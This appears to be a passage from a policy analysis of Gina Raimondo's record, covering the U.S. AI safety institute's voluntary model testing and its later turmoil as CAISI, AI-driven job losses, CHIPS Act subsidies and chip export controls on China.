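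Raimondo replied that industry had pushed for the safety institutes and supported them. This is only partly reassuring, since large developers can afford testing more easily than small ones and may welcome standards they helped to write. Three of the largest developers went through her whole term without a testing agreement and apparently faced no penalty, which is better evidence for her side. But the critics were right that the institute's role could grow. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have the institute's successor license the organisations that audit AI models. That would bring it much closer to being a regulator, though only if Congress voted for the change.

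### The institute under Trump

Much of the institute's work continued after Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* noted that the institute would still make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Its new duties included looking for back doors in rival countries' systems and opposing what the administration considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

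The centre gained partners in 2026 but became much less stable. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May his successor, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that they cover testing both before and after release. The department then removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation. Fall resigned in July, after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the director of NIST took over temporarily.

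Transformer also reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In July, however, the centre and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, work that Trump's own AI plan had called for.

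CAISI remained short of money, with about $15 million for 2026, including a share of a two-year loan. Britain's institute had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. A bill before the House would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

In June 2026 the government did stop a release, but CAISI had little to do with it. Anthropic took two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the administration ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. The order was an export control, the kind of power Raimondo had used on chips, but Americans lost access to the models too. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the order. According to Transformer,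 its findings had little influence in a struggle among the president's advisers. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Anthropic objected that the government had not specified its security concern, but said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The episode supports the safety advocates' point that stopping a release takes legal authority. It also shows why companies fear such authority when officials can use it overnight and without giving public reasons.

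Ten days before Anthropic took the models offline, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up another voluntary scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency, not CAISI, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that officials had settled the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. CAISI was reportedly going to have a "crucial" role in the new standards,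 so it may matter more than its treatment in June suggests.

### Does safety help innovation?

Besides defending testing as a way to prevent harm, Raimondo argued in San Francisco that "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation", and that testing would spare industry heavier regulation. Apart from pointing to industry's support, she offered no evidence for these claims, some of which are much stronger than others.

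Safety testing builds public trust only if people hear about the results and the results are good. The joint test told the public that users could get round a leading model's safeguards, which was useful but hardly reassuring, and CAISI has published less since June 2026. Raimondo later described public concerns that tests for biological or hacking risks would not settle. In One Decision's *US-China AI Race (ft Gina Raimondo)* (2026), she said that Americans were slow to take up AI because they feared for their jobs and distrusted big technology companies, and she mentioned the dispute over data centres and electricity prices.

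Her evidence that trust speeds adoption is a comparison with China, which she said was far ahead in using AI, partly because its people felt more secure about work. She may be right, but the Chinese state controls the economy, as she acknowledged, and it can promote a technology in ways that have nothing to do with trust.

The claim that adoption leads to innovation is easier to believe, because companies learn from customers and earn money to spend on research. Raimondo's example was Huawei, whose networks spread through much of the developing world. Huawei's success shows that wide distribution can win a market, but not that it improved the company's technology.

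The claim that testing prevents heavier regulation has held up worst. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to accept government testing, yet in 2026 it suffered the harshest restriction any American developer had faced. This is a single case, and officials largely ignored the testers. Testing might still prevent heavier regulation under a government that relied on the results.

### Raimondo on AI and jobs

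Since leaving office, Raimondo has talked less about testing and more about jobs. In San Francisco she had already warned of widespread unemployment. In McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, she said that if AI kept advancing at its current rate and displaced workers got no help, unemployment would reach 10 to 15 per cent, followed by social unrest and political violence. She called this a problem for collective action, because "No company will unilaterally slow down".

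The same logic applies to a company deciding whether to release a model that has tested badly, which is an argument against the voluntary system she ran. She seems to have moved some way towards that conclusion. When asked in July 2026 about international rules for AI, she said, "we need regulations ASAP", and named safety, cybersecurity and bioterrorism.

Raimondo's unemployment figure is a warning rather than a methodical forecast. The highest estimate in the Associated Press' *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026) is from Boston Consulting Group, which said AI could eliminate up to 25 million American jobs in five years. That is about 15 per cent of the labour force, so unemployment would come near the top of her range only if most of those people failed to find other work. Unemployment was still historically low in November 2026, but Eric Holcomb,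 the former Republican governor of Indiana and her co-founder in a new workforce group, argued that the headline figures did not show AI's effects.

The two launched that group, a nonprofit called RAISE US, in June 2026 with more than $500 million. It works with states and large employers on retraining and on incentives to keep people employed, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some of its backers are developing the technology she expects to displace workers. Her warnings came before their support, so it cannot explain them, but it may be relevant to the remedies, since AI companies can more comfortably support retraining than limits on what they sell. The advisory board also includes the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

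Raimondo told an audience at Harvard that the group had raised three quarters of a billion dollars by November. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026) reports that she had "almost no confidence" the federal government would do anything about job losses before they became a crisis.

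## Whether factory subsidies matter more than export controls

In her last weeks in office, Raimondo appeared to play down the export controls she had spent more than two years tightening. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told the Wall Street Journal, adding that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024). Asia Times presented this as a change of position by the administration's leading advocate of limiting China's access to chips.

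She explained herself three weeks later in Marketplace's *Outgoing Commerce chief*, saying that export controls had "meaningfully slowed" China's progress in making leading-edge chips, which need the most advanced manufacturing process in use. But she compared the controls to tugging on a rival runner's shirt, which helps a little, and said the only way to win was to run faster.

Raimondo had used the same image before the Journal published its article, so the correction was not hasty. In early December 2024 she returned to the defence forum where she had threatened a year earlier to control redesigned chips. Breaking Defense's *Trump's threat to abandon CHIPS Act 'horrific idea' Raimondo says* (2024) quotes her as saying there, "Holding China back matters. But it's just a speed bump."

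The interview refined her 2023 position more than reversed it. In 2023 she discussed which chips to deny China, and she never claimed that denying them would win the race. Three weeks after the "fool's errand" remark, her department issued the AI diffusion rule, the broadest chip control of her term. The remark is still hard to reconcile with the view that holding China back matters, unless she meant that nobody could do so permanently.

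### How the CHIPS Act works

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that train AI models but have relied on TSMC to make them in Taiwan. In a February 2024 speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Raimondo argued that "you can't lead in AI if you don't lead in making leading-edge chips." She said that training one large language model took tens of thousands of leading-edge chips and that the United States made none (CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo* (2024)).

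Taken literally, this was wrong, since she also said that the United States already led in AI models. Her argument is stronger as a point about risk. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, American developers would lose their supply of new chips, and no export control on China could replace it. But this makes the CHIPS Act a kind of insurance, which fits poorly with her metaphor of a running race, because a chip made in Arizona trains a model no faster than the same chip made in Taiwan. The act's $11 billion for research fits the metaphor better than its $39 billion for factories.

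Raimondo planned to spend about $28 billion of the factory money on leading-edge chipmaking, for which companies had requested more than $70 billion. She told the same audience that chief executives would ask for billions, she would tell them they'd be lucky to get half, and they would settle for less than half. She also turned away projects that wouldn't be running by 2030.

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the process behind those meetings. Commerce first offered a company non-binding preliminary terms, then investigated the project and negotiated a final award. Officials tried to find the smallest sum that would make the project profitable enough for the company to invest its own money. For 27 of the 40 projects, they secured a share of any profits above a set threshold, although Commerce does not expect many companies to reach it.

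Companies pay their own costs first and claim the money when they reach a milestone, such as finishing a building or producing a minimum number of chips. The 40 projects have 161 milestones, the last in October 2033. By July 2025 companies had reported reaching 24 of them and Commerce had paid out $6 billion. Commerce can demand money back from a company that misses certain targets.

The act also attaches its own restriction on China to the subsidies, barring recipients from materially expanding chip production there for ten years. Commerce capped expansion at 5 per cent of a factory's capacity for advanced chips and 10 per cent for older ones. The limit matters to companies like SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker with factories in China. Dan Kim, who was its chief economist before he took the same job at the CHIPS office, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan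 Khan About CHIPS* that China and the United States each made up about 45 per cent of its market.

Four companies received 84 per cent of the grants and loans. The amounts below are GAO's, as of July 2025:

| Company | Grants | Loans | Main sites | Progress or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.6bn | $5.0bn | Arizona | First factory in volume production since late 2024 |
| Intel | $7.9bn | None | Arizona, Oregon, Ohio, New Mexico | Ohio opening put back from 2026 to 2030 |
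| Micron | $6.4bn | None | New York, Idaho, Virginia | First New York factory put back from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7bn | None | Texas | Start at Taylor put back from 2024 to 2025, before the award |

Recipients can also claim a tax credit, which Raimondo called "unbelievably powerful", for building and equipping a chip factory. The credit was originally 25 per cent of the cost, and Congress raised it to 35 per cent in 2025. The median CHIPS award covered only 14 per cent of a project's expected capital cost, so the credit was probably worth more to most recipients than the award.

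### The 20 per cent forecast

In the same speech Raimondo predicted that by 2030 the United States would make roughly 20 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips, which process information. Commerce was still using that estimate when GAO reported in December 2025. Outside forecasts are in the same range, though they count different things. TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* projected 22 per cent of advanced contract manufacturing by 2030. In *Semiconductors Power the Modern World*, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members benefit from the subsidies, projected 28 per cent of logic chips below 10 nanometres. For chips of all kinds, SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projected that the American share would rise only from 10 per cent in 2022 to 14 per cent in 2032.

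The clearest progress is in Phoenix. TSMC's first factory there makes 4-nanometre chips, with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the factory was contributing to the company's profits. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it this year. TSMC has brought forward 3-nanometre production at its second factory from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)).

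The forecast could come true even if the newest chips are not made in the United States. Commerce counts anything at 5 nanometres or below as leading-edge, so the first Phoenix factory qualifies. But TSMC aims to begin making chips with a much newer process, A14, in 2028 and has given no date for using it in Arizona (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). An AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to fast memory, and TSMC only started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026.

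It is also unclear how much of this the CHIPS Act caused. TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020, two years before the act, and planned to spend $12 billion. Its commitment grew to $65 billion under Biden and is now $265 billion. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest increase to a trade deal with Taiwan, while TSMC's chairman cited demand from American customers. Neither mentioned the grants, which now cover about 2.5 per cent of the total.

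Some evidence suggests, however, that subsidies mattered. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found that chip companies started hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the act. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix factory on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the tax credit's deadline for starting construction.

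### Cost, delay and conditions

Critics who think the programme is poor value can point to costs that a grant does not remove. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* estimates that constructing a factory, excluding equipment, costs at least twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. Labour, which is a recurring annual cost, accounts for about half of the overall difference in production costs. The estimate is for a factory making much older, 28-nanometre chips, so the gap may differ for the most advanced chips.

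President Trump called the CHIPS Act "so bad" during his 2024 campaign and said high tariffs would bring the factories without subsidies. Lutnick later argued that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value was more appropriate. TSMC and Micron have since met that standard by promising to invest more. No company has publicly given up any of its award, and Micron received another $275 million. Raimondo told the 2024 forum that tariffs "have their place" but could not substitute for investment in research, workers and infrastructure.

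The complaint about delay is better founded. Biden signed the act in August 2022, and Commerce announced its first final award more than two years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found that TSMC cited uncertainty over the funding when it postponed its second factory. One applicant said getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". Other causes of delay were outside the department's control. TSMC could not find enough workers who could install its equipment, and Intel said its Ohio schedule depended on demand.

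Commerce also asked applicants about childcare, training and small or disadvantaged suppliers. Critics regard such conditions as social policy that slows a national security programme. The Congressional Research Service agrees that fewer criteria might speed up reviews. But it does not list these conditions among the reasons companies gave for postponing factories, and GAO found that officials gave the most weight to economic and national security. The conditions probably added time and paperwork without determining which factories got built.

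Dependence on a few firms is harder to avoid, because very few companies can make leading-edge chips. Spreading the money more widely would have paid for more factories making older chips and fewer making the leading-edge chips AI needs. This dependence was riskiest with Intel, which pushed out its chief executive days after Commerce completed the company's award.

### Permits

Raimondo blames permitting for much of the difficulty of building in the United States. In November 2026 she told a Harvard audience that officials had warned her it would take seven years to start construction. She recalled answering, "Hell no! We're not going to do that." According to The Harvard Crimson, she got little support from the White House and worked with senators from both parties to treat chip production as a national security matter and bypass the permits. The Building Chips in America Act exempted certain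 CHIPS projects from federal environmental review. She did not want to abolish such rules, and called Trump's idea of faster permits for anyone investing $1 billion a "blank check".

The McKinsey Global Institute disputes how much permitting matters, saying permits add only a few months because companies can obtain them while they build. Micron's experience in New York partly supports Raimondo. Its plan to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland still required a federal review, which reportedly delayed the schedule, and the project faced legal challenges after work began in January 2026. But TSMC started its first Phoenix factory before the act passed, so the seven-year warning did not apply everywhere.

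### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's grants into a 9.9 per cent stake in the company. It argued generally that it could get "better" deals than Biden had, and in this case the government received shares in return for $8.9 billion it would otherwise have given away. The terms also discourage Intel from selling its factories, because the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in the manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. Lutnick said Intel was "excited" to have the country as a shareholder, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*.

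Raimondo told McKinsey that she worried about the government taking equity stakes in companies. A company that believes its government shareholder won't let it fail may become less competitive, she said, and state-owned companies around the world are not the most innovative. She prefers one-time subsidies and tax incentives, which leave politicians fewer investment decisions to make.

Her objection is partly a prediction that nobody can test yet, but the deal immediately took away the government's best means of making Intel build the factories. In the longer text of her Journal interview, which Nenni reposted as *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*, she said Intel's money would stop if it failed to do what it had promised. The new agreement released Intel from the milestones in its original factory award and promised it $5.7 billion as soon as practicable.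 The government did gain a share of any future profits.

### Huawei and the gap with China

Raimondo's comparison also depends on how much the controls achieve. In August 2023, while she was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. American officials took the timing as a boast that the controls had failed. In April 2024 she told CBS News that the controls were working, because Huawei's chip was years behind American ones.

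She was right about the gap. SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process, and TSMC had been producing chips of that class in volume since 2018. But China was also behind before the 2022 controls, so the gap alone does not show that the controls worked.

Later estimates put China well behind in both quality and quantity. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. China already had about five times that number of Nvidia's H20s. That December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's output would be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, and forecast 4 per cent for 2026. McGuire worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and favours strict controls. The McKinsey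 Global Institute lists only TSMC and Samsung as contract manufacturers of leading-edge chips at scale, which is consistent with his account.

Supporters of the controls argue that restrictions on manufacturing equipment keep this gap open. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories can partly make up for this by repeating the printing steps on older machines, but this costs more and produces fewer working chips, while TSMC moves on to newer processes.

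Opponents reply that the controls gave Huawei the customers Nvidia lost. Chinese technology companies once had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips, but their purchases now help pay for better ones. Raimondo partly agrees. She told McKinsey that "diffusion is the way to win in tech" and that controls should cover only products in which the United States is truly ahead.

But China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022. Kim began covering semiconductors for the US government in 2015, and he recalled that a couple of months later officials urgently wanted a study of China's efforts to dominate the industry. China has since added the most capacity in mature chips, which American controls mostly don't cover. In 2026 Beijing held back H200s that Washington was willing to license. The controls may have made the effort more urgent, but Beijing evidently wanted a domestic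 industry even when foreign chips were available.

The best evidence on this question would be how many working advanced chips Chinese factories make each month and how much of their equipment is Chinese. If the controls are keeping China behind, output should stall at the steps that need banned machines. If they are speeding up China's self-sufficiency, Chinese toolmakers should be improving faster in the kinds of equipment China cannot import than in those it still can, and faster than they were before 2022. Sales of the H200 could also have shown whether Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia when they could choose, but Beijing is restricting the imports, so low sales are weak evidence of what those companies want.
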